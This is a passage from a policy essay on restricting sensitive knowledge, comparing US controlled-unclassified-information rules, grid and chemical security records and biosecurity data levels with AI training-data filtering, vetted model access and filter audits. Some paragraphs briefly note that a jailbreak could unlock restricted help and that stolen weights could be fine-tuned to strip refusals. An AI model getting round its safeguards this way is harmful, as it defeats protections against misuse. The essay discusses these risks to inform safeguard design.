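O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model and a separate database of the sensitive text. When a user asks a question, software would check which documents that person may see, find the relevant ones and add them to the prompt. The model would answer from the text without having trained on it. The database's owner could record each search, withdraw a user's access or delete a document without retraining the model.

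This comes closest to need to know. A hospital could let its poison specialists search treatment records while keeping other staff out, and a utility could let an engineer consult documents about one site for six months. The usual rules for the documents would still apply. If the engineer wanted to put her CEII file into a commercial model, FERC might also have to approve anyone at the company running the model who could read her prompts.

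The model still has to interpret what it retrieves. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, the model received each question with the single abstract it was based on. A specialist might need the model to compare 30 technical reports and identify one that is wrong, which requires background knowledge that the filter may have removed.

The database also conflicts with circuit breaking, which stopped the filtered models from using supplied text, so a developer would have to leave this safeguard out of the version for trusted users. The developer would also have to keep those users' conversations out of future training data, or the restricted text could end up in the next model's weights.

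If someone steals a filtered model, the database stays protected as long as its owner stores it elsewhere. The arrangement also suits open-weight models, because a developer could publish the model while each hospital or utility kept its own documents. But people could also give the published model hazardous text from other sources, and the developer could not stop them.

### Separate models

A developer could instead train a filtered model for the public and a specialist model for vetted users. The specialist model could learn the subject thoroughly, so it should be better at answering questions that require more than one document. But everyone with access could ask about everything it had learned. For example, an engineer approved to study corrosion might also be able to ask about toxic releases.

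Pretraining two large models from scratch would roughly double the cost of pretraining. Continuing to train the filtered model on the removed text would be cheaper, though the model's resistance to retraining would slow the developer as well as an attacker. But the developer would have all the removed documents and more computing power than an attacker.

With separate models, the developer can publish the general one and keep the specialist one on its own servers. It has to guard only the specialist weights closely, but a single theft would expose all the specialist knowledge. Any organisation running its own copy of the specialist model would need equally strong security.

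### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic chose the third arrangement for two models it released on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

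With this arrangement, a developer does not have to train a second model and can correct an overcautious safeguard without retraining from scratch. Vetted users also get a model with the background knowledge as well as the facts, which avoids the main weakness of the restricted database.

But the public version also contains that knowledge, so its safety depends on the safeguards working every time. A reliable jailbreak for Fable could give someone some of the help that Anthropic reserves for Mythos users. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without outside monitoring and try to remove its refusals through fine-tuning. A developer that uses this arrangement therefore cannot safely publish the weights of either version.

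Granting access by field of work also resembles the lawful government purpose test more than need to know. A biomedical laboratory may have a good reason to use the less restricted model on one project but not on the next. A developer could ask for a statement of need for each project, as FERC does, but this would be slow for researchers who ask hundreds of different questions a week. Monitoring approved users may be more practical than asking them to predict what they will need.

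A developer could combine the three arrangements by filtering out the small amount of material that almost no user needs, keeping ordinary toxicology in the model behind safeguards, and leaving documents about particular sites in databases run by their owners. Someone who stole the model would then get the toxicology but neither the filtered material nor the site documents.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

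All three arrangements assume that the developer already has the sensitive text. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controls on new biological data that would apply earlier. Their plan, also set out in *Science* in February 2026, is the most developed of its kind. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much the data would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
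|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 | Data that could teach a model general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on hazardous properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must also prove their identity |
| 3 | Data on hazardous properties of viruses likely to infect people | Users also need approval for the particular use |
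| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural viruses | Users also undergo screening beforehand |

The lower levels mainly establish who is using the data. Only level 3 tests the user's purpose, much as a need-to-know rule does, so most researchers would never have to justify a project to a data reviewer.

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system, and reviewers would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States already handle health records this way, though not for training large AI models. The system would not let researchers export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, so the plan treats a trained model as a possible copy of its data.

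Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, using a simple tool from the board. Local or regional committees would check the classification, and the board would review the most worrying experiments. The rules would cover privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. The plan would also lift restrictions on data about a virus causing a serious outbreak.

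The evidence for the levels is encouraging but limited. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of its training data, and like Evo 2 it did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the experimental results that the upper levels protect. If models can generalise well enough from less restricted data, the levels will need revision.

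The plan also does not restrict existing public data, which makes it more practical but limits what it can prevent. Its effect would grow slowly as laboratories produced better data than people could already download. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, because a developer could otherwise get equivalent data from a laboratory abroad.

### A version for chemistry or infrastructure

A chemical version would first need evidence about which data matters. Researchers could train models with and without different kinds of harmless chemical data and measure what each kind adds. Controls on new data would probably achieve less than in biology because so much hazardous chemistry is already public or derivable. They would make the most sense for large collections of unpublished experimental results.

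Companies hold much of that data, so rules that applied only to government grants would not cover it. A board would need legal authority over private laboratories and a lasting source of support. The chemical security programme shows the risk of a lapse, because CISA could no longer enforce the programme's rules once its authority expired, as the compliance publisher J. J. Keller notes. The levels would also need to leave safety, treatment and detection data open, and to give responders quick access to restricted data during an accident.

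Infrastructure is a better fit because the owners of a site usually hold the most sensitive documents and their contents are hard to deduce. Some of the structure already exists, since ISO New England and the other petitioners say the operator of the Texas grid may further restrict access to infrastructure information that poses a high security risk. FERC could similarly keep ordinary CEII available under an agreement but let outside researchers analyse the most sensitive files only inside a secure system.

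Such a scheme would have to apply wherever the data went. FERC's CEII rules cover information that FERC creates or receives, but grid operators often exchange the same kind of information among themselves without those protections. The agreements would also need to address AI directly. FERC's general agreement limits use to the stated purpose but does not mention training a model. It is therefore unclear whether an engineer who is allowed to analyse a file may also fine-tune a model on it, and who could then use that model.

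### Delay and unequal access

Vetting takes time, and some people cannot wait. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide. Their own plan would guarantee a quick answer, which would require enough reviewers. The New York grid operator alone has processed between 1,421 and 2,461 CEII requests a year. If each took two hours, the busiest year would have required nearly 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time staff.

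A doctor treating a poisoned patient has no time to apply for access. Developers could approve poison centres and fire services in advance, much as FERC approves a person for the rest of the year. They could also leave emergency advice in the general model, so that only unusual questions would need approval. Even the grid companies that want stricter rules warn that excessive protection could hold back research and new power projects.

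Vetting also favours large institutions. A university with lawyers, a security office and well-known scientists can complete an application more easily than a small laboratory or a volunteer fire department. When the National Archives proposed its CUI rule, academic organisations complained that meeting the security standards could be very expensive. The Archives refused to relax the standards, reasoning that information needs the same protection after an agency shares it. Bloomfield and colleagues want public funding for a shared research environment so that small laboratories can take part, but they still expect users to pay fees towards running it.

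Some people may need access for reasons that a list of approved professions doesn't cover. FERC has a separate agreement for journalists and a simpler route for landowners near a project. A developer that accepted applications only from companies and research institutes would exclude both groups, along with residents trying to understand the risks from a nearby plant. It could instead publish its criteria and let applicants show a need that is not on its list.

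Developers also have mixed incentives when they vet their own users. They earn money from customers they approve, but may face blame if one causes harm, so they could be too lenient with a large customer and too strict with an unknown one. An outside body with no stake in the sale could decide difficult applications, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data.

Filtering without any special access would treat every applicant alike, but access would still be unequal. A wealthy laboratory could train its own model on the public text that was filtered out, while a poison centre with a small budget could not. Vetted access could reduce this inequality if small organisations could realistically obtain it. It would work best if little material were restricted, because each harmless subject included in the restrictions would add applicants and lengthen waits.

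## Compliance failures, leaks and oversight

Access rules protect information only if agencies implement them and recipients follow them. In the CUI programme, about half of agencies had not finished writing their policies almost fourteen years after the 2010 order, and most evidence of compliance is self-reported. AI developers' filters get even less outside checking, although a filter is in some ways easier to audit than an agency.

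### Half-finished after fourteen years

Each year the Information Security Oversight Office asks agencies to report their progress in implementing the controlled unclassified information program. Its figures for the end of fiscal year 2024 cover 15 cabinet-level departments and 67 independent agencies.

| Requirement | Complete | Pending | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI policy | 50% | 45% | 5% |
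| Physical safeguards | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Safeguards for information systems | 41% | 54% | 5% |

The policies were due by the end of 2020, and both kinds of safeguard a year later. The office blames the delays on the pandemic and a National Security Council review that began in June 2022. The council was considering replacing the 2010 order, so many agencies paused their work to wait for new rules, which never came.

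Some agencies expected to need several more years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence planned to finish its policy at the end of 2029, and the Interior Department planned to finish its physical safeguards in 2031. Even the National Archives, which runs the programme for the whole government, had not completed its own policy. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reported that it had met all three requirements.

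"Complete" means an agency says it has the policy or safeguard, not that its staff follow the rules. The Defense Department also reported all three as complete, yet its inspector general has found many CUI documents without the required markings. The oversight office's CUI figures come from the agencies' own answers, but it checks classified programmes more directly. In 2024 it visited five agencies and found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents it read.

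Such answers can be unreliable. Agencies told the office they spent $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell whether spending had changed or agencies had counted it differently.

In September 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office withdrew the expired deadlines and told agencies they must already have a working programme. Agencies must inspect their own programmes at least once a year and report the results, so the government will still depend heavily on self-reporting.

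### From agency to subcontractor

Suppose an agency hires an engineering firm to assess industrial sites, and the firm pays a smaller company to draw the plans. The CUI regulation binds the agency, but it applies to the two companies only through their contracts. The drawing company may never deal with the agency, so it depends on the engineering firm to pass on the right instructions.

Instructions often go wrong when the agency first passes them to the engineering firm. If the agency hands over an unmarked report, the firm may not realise that it needs protection, and the drawing company is even less likely to. A nervous firm may instead treat everything as CUI, which makes the drawing company pay to protect ordinary drawings. The September notice lists twelve matters that agencies must explain to a prime contractor, including which supplied information is CUI, how to recognise CUI that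 the contractor creates, and what the penalties are. The notice binds the contractor only if the agency writes its terms into the contract.

In January 2025, procurement officials proposed a government-wide contract clause to standardise these terms. In its August 2025 report, the oversight office said the rule had gone back to the White House budget office for review by other agencies. Without such a clause, a company that works for three agencies may have to follow three sets of instructions.

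Self-assessment is another weak point. Defence contractors that handle CUI must meet 110 security requirements, and most have scored their own compliance on a scale from 110 down to −203. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

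MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle a False Claims Act case. The law lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In May 2025 Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's business, paid $8.4 million to settle allegations about an insecure system. Georgia Tech's research corporation settled for $875,000 in September.

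The government can bring these cases without proving that anyone stole information, so it can punish carelessness before any harm occurs. But the cases usually depend on an insider who knows about the false score and is willing to report it. With only a handful of settlements among tens of thousands of contractors, it is hard to estimate how many other scores are wrong.

Theft can also happen before information reaches a contractor. In January 2024 an intruder broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, the system through which chemical facilities sent vulnerability assessments and security plans to CISA. The agency found no evidence that the intruder had copied the data, but warned facilities that someone might have gained access to it. A letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley, 2026) goes further, describing a release of "critical information about the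 operation of U.S. infrastructure".

### The Pentagon's outside checks

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) so that contractors would no longer be the only judges of their own security. Its first phase, which began in November 2025, relies mainly on self-assessment. In the second phase, due on 10 November 2026, many companies that handle CUI would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor.

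In July 2026, the Pentagon halted the second phase of its cybersecurity certification programme (CMMC), kept the self-assessments and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). The decision followed concerns about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, 2026, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*). By late October, the Pentagon's task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme's long-standing problems (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*).

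There were also too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who wanted thousands instead of the existing 100 or so. The Pentagon had estimated that about 76,600 companies would need an outside assessment every three years, or roughly 25,500 a year. The programme would need about 490 assessors if each completed one assessment a week, or about 2,100 if each completed one a month.

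*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that self-assessment scores reached a record high in 2026, but contractors doubted their accuracy. Two surveys covered in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) provide similar evidence. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, the companies behind those surveys, sell security and compliance services, so they benefit if contractors worry. However, contractors have little reason to invent doubts about their own scores.

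Despite the pause, most respondents to a survey by the assessment company Redspin were still working towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Companies that answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on certification than most.

Even a flawless assessment would cover only the security of a contractor's systems. The assessor does not check whether the documents on those systems deserved protection, or whether the agency forgot to mark other documents that did.

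### The 2014 grid leak

One of the best-documented leaks of energy infrastructure information began at the top of an agency, so outside checks on contractors would not have prevented it. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) reconstructs what happened.

In early 2013 FERC's chairman asked his staff to identify the most important substations in the US grid and simulate their failure. He mentioned the results to industry officials on the day the staff first briefed him. In April he asked for a closed meeting where companies could see maps of the substations and their vulnerabilities. A senior official suggested using generic simulations instead, but the chairman refused. Between June and October FERC briefed companies, federal officials and congressional staff.

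He had a good reason to share the analysis, since the owners of the substations could not fix weaknesses they did not know about. But his staff were worried, and one senior official wrote that the analysis "would serve as a very nice road map to someone planning such attacks".

The chairman let the staff treat the analysis as CEII, but nobody formally designated it. The inspector general received 106 signed non-disclosure agreements, 103 of them from industry, and found that some federal officials and congressional staff had seen the material without signing one. Staff labelled different versions inconsistently. Someone took parts of the analysis out of the building on a portable device and a personal laptop without permission. Patel adds in *OIG* that employees without security clearances could open at least one presentation and that staff had sent it by unsecured email.

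Nobody settled whether the analysis was classified, either. FERC staff raised the question in July 2013 and Energy Department officials raised it again in October, but FERC, which could not classify documents itself, did not ask for a formal review until July 2014. National media had already mentioned the analysis in February 2014 and attributed the information to the chairman, who had since left office.

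He told investigators that he considered the information unclassified because it came from public sources. He acknowledged discussing the general nature of the vulnerabilities with at least one journalist but denied releasing specifics. The inspector general could not fully reconcile his version of events with the staff's, partly because his email account contained no messages from a relevant period in late 2013. Messages in other people's accounts supported the staff's version of how FERC had handled the analysis.

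In August 2014 the Energy Department ruled that the analysis was unclassified because its worst outcomes depended on highly unlikely assumptions. The inspector general accepted the ruling but noticed that FERC had contradicted itself by warning companies for months about potentially devastating results, then telling the reviewers that the scenarios were "hypothetical" and based on public documents. The ruling leaves some doubt about how much harm the leak could have done, but FERC had still done a poor job of controlling a document it believed to be dangerous.

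FERC's CEII procedure existed to protect documents that companies sent it, and staff did not know how to handle a sensitive document they had produced themselves. FERC had never trained them on its guidelines, and some did not realise that combining public facts could produce something that needed protection. A ranked list of flagged documents could be sensitive for the same reason, so a developer should decide who may see it before anyone makes it.

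The inspector general also found no penalty for people who disclosed such information after leaving federal service or who had never joined it. FERC (2016) adopted sanctions for employees and certain other people who knowingly and wilfully disclose CEII. The law behind the rule, as quoted by FERC, lists commissioners, officers, employees and agents of FERC and the Energy Department. It does not mention outsiders, but FERC can still bind them through a non-disclosure agreement.

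### Contracting documents in ChatGPT

In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of CISA, reportedly uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The story came out in January 2026. The documents were unclassified but marked For Official Use Only, and the uploads set off internal security alerts, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm.

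SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT* recounts that Gottumukkala had special permission to use ChatGPT when other employees could not. CISA described the permission as "short-term and limited". The department had its own chatbot, DHSChat, for staff. In February Grassley asked CISA for the findings of the review and a list of the documents, and asked whether anyone had requested that OpenAI remove the files.

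The monitoring software detected the uploads but did not keep the documents inside the department. A senior official's exemption had removed the rule that might have done so. The documents carried the old label even though the department had reported its CUI policy as complete by the end of fiscal 2024. The department could not give a date for finishing the safeguards on its information systems.

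Experts disagreed about the danger. Ensar Seker, a security officer at the company SOCRadar, told ClearanceJobs that nobody could fully verify what would happen to documents uploaded to a public service. Ross Coffman, a retired general who runs an AI company, said that information placed in commercial language models "becomes accessible to all". That goes too far. An upload gives the provider a copy, but for the contents to reach other users through the model, several more things have to happen:

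1. The provider keeps the conversation.
2. It selects the conversation for training, which many consumer services allow unless the user opts out.
3. Its cleaning software fails to remove the sensitive text.
4. A later model learns enough from the text to reveal it.

Chatbots do not normally change their parameters during a conversation, so an agency that acts quickly may get a document deleted before a model is trained on it. A large model would probably retain little from a single contracting document. The risk grows if many employees paste in the same text, or if a leaked copy spreads across websites that developers collect for pretraining.

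### The March 2026 notice

Two months after the story broke, the oversight office issued a notice on AI (ISOO, 2026). It prohibits agency staff from entering CUI into AI systems that connect to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments that do not meet the standards for protecting CUI. The notice distinguishes "open" systems, such as chatbots that learn from what users type, from "closed" ones, which change only when an administrator updates them. A third type takes in outside information but does not pass on what users enter.

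These descriptions should help officials ask a vendor the right questions, but the ban is awkwardly worded. Taken literally, it covers every AI system with an internet connection, which could rule out secure cloud services that agencies have approved for CUI. The notice also tells agencies to involve their technology and security staff when deciding whether a system may handle CUI, which suggests its drafters did not intend the ban to be so broad.

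Agencies have little room for formal exceptions to the CUI rules. A later notice, which ISOO summarises, confirms that they may waive marking requirements for some material that stays within the agency, or waive requirements in exigent circumstances. An agency's wish to try a new tool would not qualify for either waiver.

The March notice is a sensible control on one route into training data, but it does not bind a subcontractor's employee unless a contract does, and it cannot remove text that is already online. Developers could catch some of the remaining material by searching user conversations and newly collected web pages for CUI markings and holding any matches for review before training, though this would miss unmarked copies.

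### What developers disclose

Agencies at least have to answer a yearly questionnaire. AI developers can mostly choose whether to filter hazardous text and how much to disclose about their filtering, and most disclose little.

AI development also has a chain of suppliers. A developer may buy a dataset from one company, train on text generated by another company's model, and release a model that a third company adapts. Each company may assume that another has done the filtering. A developer that carefully filters its web data could reintroduce some hazardous knowledge by training on answers from an unfiltered model.

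One developer's failure to filter its training data can also defeat the purpose of another's filtering, because people can download an equally capable unfiltered model instead. Responsible developers therefore have a reason to support a common requirement rather than rely on each company to filter voluntarily.

Existing rules impose few requirements on filtering. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that may pose systemic risks, the code lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure, but it doesn't set an error rate or specify any text that developers must remove. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of training content, which mainly covers where the data came from.

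California's Assembly Bill 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. A developer could probably satisfy that part with a sentence or two about removing harmful content. Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but does not require them to filter their training data. From these disclosures, an outsider would learn that a filter existed, and perhaps its purpose, but not whether it worked.

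### What an audit could test

Unlike an inspector visiting an agency, an auditor of a filter can rerun the filter on the same text and see exactly what it removes. She would first need the developer's written definition of hazardous text, the filter with its settings, and secure access to both the removed and the kept documents.

Removed documents are easier to audit than retained ones. Specialists could read a random sample of 400 and estimate the harmless share to within about five percentage points. The auditor should take separate samples for subjects where false positives tend to cluster, such as toxicology.

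Kept documents are harder to audit because so few of them are hazardous. The earlier hypothetical filter catches 95% of 10,000 hazardous documents in a dataset of 100 million. It misses 500, or about 1 in 198,000 of the documents it keeps. A random sample of 10,000 kept documents would have a 95% chance of containing no hazardous ones, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the filter was perfect. Specialists would need to read almost 600,000 kept documents to have a 95% chance of finding a hazardous one.

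The auditor could narrow the search with a second classifier that works differently from the developer's. Suppose it flags 20,000 documents, including 400 of the 500 hazardous ones that the developer's filter missed. Specialists who read a random 300 of the flagged documents would find about six of the missed ones on average. They could then see what kinds of text the filter misses, but they would not find hazardous documents that both classifiers overlook.

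A separate test set gives a better estimate of the share of hazardous documents the filter catches. Specialists could collect 200 such documents without using the filter, keep them secret from the developer, and run the filter on them. If it caught 190, the estimate would be 95%, plus or minus about three percentage points. The documents would have to resemble real web text in style, length and language, because Anthropic's experiment showed that tidy synthetic examples can be misleading.

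Error rates do not show what a model has learned, so the auditor should also ask the developer to train two small models identically except for the filter. She would compare their answers to confidential questions about hazards and to practical safety questions. Because small models may not predict how a large one behaves, she should put the same questions to the model the developer plans to release.

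An auditor who has tested a filter also has to know that the developer used it. Before training, the developer could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the filtered dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor could later check the stored data against the fingerprint, then repeat a short stretch of training and check whether the results match the developer's records.

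Such an audit would need far fewer assessors than the Pentagon's programme, because few companies train the most capable models. But the Pentagon's contractors hire and pay the firms that assess them, which gives those firms a reason to be lenient. A public body or a pooled industry fund could instead choose and pay a filter's auditors, and the developer should not choose the samples they check.

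The auditor can publish much of this without exposing the hazardous list.

| Test | What only the auditor and developer see | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Removed text | The documents and the reasons for removing them | Share judged harmless, by broad subject |
| Kept text | Missed documents and the searches that found them | Whether the filter met an agreed standard |
| Separate test set | The documents, which only the auditor keeps | Share caught, with its margin of error |
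| Paired models | Hazard questions and answers | Difference in scores, and results on safety knowledge |

Someone seeking to misuse the model could use a table of miss rates for individual chemicals or techniques to find where the model was most likely to have useful knowledge. The auditor should publish only a single miss rate for chemical hazards as a whole and give the table to the developer, who can use it to repair the filter.

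## Correcting, challenging and ending controls

The CUI regulation provides two ways to correct the mistakes that audits find. A control can end on a date or after an event that the agency chose in advance, and people who hold a document can challenge its designation. The published filtering experiments included nothing similar, and a developer would have to change either procedure considerably to use it.

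### How a control should end

If an inspector's report on a chemical plant carries a decontrol date of 1 January 2030, anyone authorised to hold the report can treat it as decontrolled from that day without asking the agency. An event can replace the date, but under the Code of Federal Regulations it must be foreseeable, and any holder must be able to verify it without special knowledge. The plant's closure would qualify, but a fall in the terrorist threat would not, because most holders could not tell when it had happened.

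The September 2026 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office requires all CUI to carry a date or event for ending controls. A date is hard to choose for something like a site plan, which stays sensitive as long as the layout stays the same. An official who has to write something may pick a date decades away, so an event such as the site's demolition or rebuilding would often be better.

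Labels can remain after the control has ended. Holders must indicate that information is no longer controlled if they reuse or release it, but otherwise they do not have to mark old copies. If an agency decontrols a report early, someone with an old copy may go on protecting it for years.

### Who can challenge a designation

Anyone authorised to hold CUI who believes in good faith that a designation is wrong should tell the agency that shared it, according to eCFR's *CUI Program Management*, the part of the regulation that covers disputes. Holders should also speak up if they receive unmarked information that seems to need control, so a challenge can lead to more protection as well as less. The agency must then do five things:

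1. Acknowledge the challenge.
2. Say when it expects to respond.
3. Let the challenger explain why the designation is wrong.
4. Give contact details for the official who will decide.
5. Allow authorised holders to remain anonymous, and protect challengers from retaliation.

A document stays controlled while a challenge is pending. A challenger who disagrees with the answer can go to the Information Security Oversight Office, and then appeal through the White House budget office to the president. Some categories have their own dispute procedures, and courts handle access to documents involved in litigation.

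NASA's *Anonymous CUI Challenge* is a web form that does not record the sender's username. An agency cannot reply to someone who leaves no contact details. The September notice partly solves this by requiring agencies to tell all authorised holders, including those at other agencies, what they decided. This will be difficult when a contractor has passed the document to other companies and the agency has no complete list of who has it.

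The procedure also leaves out the people whom a needless control affects most. Someone who lives near the plant can request the report under the Freedom of Information Act but cannot challenge its designation, because only authorised holders can do that. Authorised holders have less reason to challenge it because they already have the report.

### No published counts

The government does not appear to publish how many CUI challenges agencies receive or how many documents they decontrol. The reporting form in the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Program Annual Report* (2019) covered waivers, training and safeguards, but not challenges or decontrols. The Information Security Oversight Office gave no figures for either in its report on fiscal year 2024.

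The National Archives inspector general's *Information Security Oversight Office Performance Audit* (2024) found that the office had not carried out all its CUI responsibilities or fully documented its controls over the data it collects. Under the September notice, agencies are to report every year on "status, challenges, misuse, and metrics". If "challenges" means formal challenges and not just difficulties, a future report may include the first counts of formal challenges.

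The classification system does publish such figures. Members of the public can ask an agency to declassify a document and, if it refuses twice, appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents. It declassified 20 in full and 6 in part, and upheld the agency's decision on 7.

The panel released at least part of 79% of the documents, which shows that outside review can change many decisions that an agency has already defended. The figure is not an estimate of how much the government overclassifies, because people appeal when they expect to win.

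The panel is also slow. That year it received 34 new appeals and disposed of 58, 44 of them without a decision. About 1,200 were waiting, and at a net reduction of 24 a year, the backlog would take 50 years to clear. Only one challenge came from an authorised holder, at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark the information in finer detail.

### Labels that outlive their rules

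People can keep using a label after it is abolished. The Defense Department cancelled For Official Use Only in March 2020, but its inspector general later warned the department's leaders that officials were still putting the label on new documents.

The Coast Guard began replacing the label only on 20 July 2026, more than fifteen years after the order that created CUI. *Coast Guard adopts ‘CUI’ framework to better protect sensitive information* (Barido, 2026) tells staff to type the new markings by hand until the service updates its computer systems. Staff do not have to re-mark old files that stay under Coast Guard control, but they must review a file before releasing it.

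The CUI regulation voids old labels such as For Official Use Only (FOUO), and a file's old label doesn't show whether it qualifies as CUI. Agencies are supposed to review documents from before 14 November 2016 and re-mark those that qualify, but they can waive this for files they keep if the work would be too burdensome. Barido told staff to safeguard and share CUI "exactly as you did for FOUO material". That instruction makes the change easier to follow, but it could carry old habits of overmarking into the new system.

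A filter can also stay in use after the reasons for it no longer apply. If a developer reuses one keyword list for several generations of models, the list may keep removing text that has become easy to find elsewhere and will miss terms that scientists have adopted since.

### Chemical facility records after the lapse

Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) shows what can happen when the rules behind a control end but the documents remain. The legal authority for the chemical facility security programme expired on 28 July 2023. CISA's *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* explains that facilities no longer had to report their chemicals of interest, submit assessments, accept inspections or follow their security plans. The government also stopped checking facility workers against its terrorist watchlist. It had been vetting about 500,000 people.

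CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024) acknowledged that the text of the CVI rule was "inactive", but said that the agency still protected all records designated as CVI before the lapse. CISA relied on another law, which requires it to protect the material it receives and use that material only for official duties. People who want the records still need training, authorised user status and a need to know. They now apply by emailing a form because the online application is closed, and the White House budget office approved this arrangement in May 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CISA’s Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information ICR* (2025).

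The substitute law fits the agency's own files better than copies held elsewhere. CISA "expects" other holders to protect CVI with equal care, but the consequences for a company that did not are less clear.

The lapse also left newer security plans with less protection than older ones, even though the newer plans would be more useful to an attacker. A plan that a facility submitted in 2022 is still CVI, but one the same facility writes in 2026 is not. The owner could voluntarily submit the new plan to CISA as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), but nobody can require it to.

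The programme was still discontinued when GAO examined the consequences in September 2026. GAO's *Chemical Security* reports that CISA can no longer collect the information it needs to identify high-risk facilities. The agency had 52 active staff working on chemical security at the end of fiscal 2025, down from 214 a year earlier. When GAO asked for the programme's old inspection and enforcement data, CISA no longer kept it in a form GAO could readily review, and GAO judged it too unreliable to use.

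Keeping the old site records secret is reasonable, since many plants have probably changed little since 2023. But Congress let the programme end without deciding how long the protection should last or who should review it. A developer could leave a similar gap by disbanding the team that maintains a filter it still uses.

### Why filters are harder to correct

A person who holds a marked document can see the marking, but an author whose article a filter removed receives no notice. Many authors would not object, and some would prefer to keep their work out of training data altogether. Users have more reason to complain, but they cannot tell whether a model gives poor answers on a subject because the filter removed the relevant text or because the text was too rare for the model to learn from.

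Developers also take longer to put a correction into effect.

| Mistake | What an agency can do | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted harmless text | Lift the control, so holders can stop applying it at once | Supply the text at run time now, and include it in later training |
| Missed hazardous text | Designate and mark it, though copies may have spread | Remove it from the next dataset, while the current model keeps what it learned |

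Supplying missing text at run time is the quickest repair, but it gives the model only the text someone thinks to supply. A model that has lost much of its knowledge of toxicology may need further training before it can judge which of two treatment guides applies.

Missing hazardous text is a worse mistake than removing harmless text, because the knowledge is hard to erase after training and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. A developer can therefore correct overfiltering gradually, but has to catch most hazardous text before training begins.

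### Releasing data in an emergency

Corrections matter most when people suddenly need restricted information. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, suggests that much early laboratory data on how changes in the coronavirus affected its behaviour might have fallen into the top two of the Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed. Researchers would need approval for each use of data at those levels.

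Scientists openly shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome sequence on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, research groups were studying the virus, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues propose letting expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January a panel might not yet have met, and it would have had to act before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

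The post is a thought experiment and does not estimate how long the delay would have been. Large vaccine companies might already have had approval, so the controls might have slowed them little. Smaller laboratories that had never worked on such viruses would have been more likely to wait. The post supports the levels overall and proposes only an exception that works quickly.

One answer is to choose the trigger in advance, as an agency does when it sets a decontrol event. The trigger would have to come early. If restrictions had ended only when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, researchers would have waited about two months after the first sequence appeared. An earlier trigger, such as a health agency confirming that a new virus is spreading between people, would cause more false alarms, and nobody can take back data once researchers have downloaded it. The first step could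 therefore be to give many more laboratories fast access and decide on full publication later.

In an emergency, the CUI programme lets an agency's head or senior CUI official waive its requirements without convening a panel, unless another law forbids it. The official must record the waiver, protect the information in other ways and restore the requirements when the emergency ends. ISOO (2026), which oversees the programme, plans to check agencies' use of waivers in its annual reporting.

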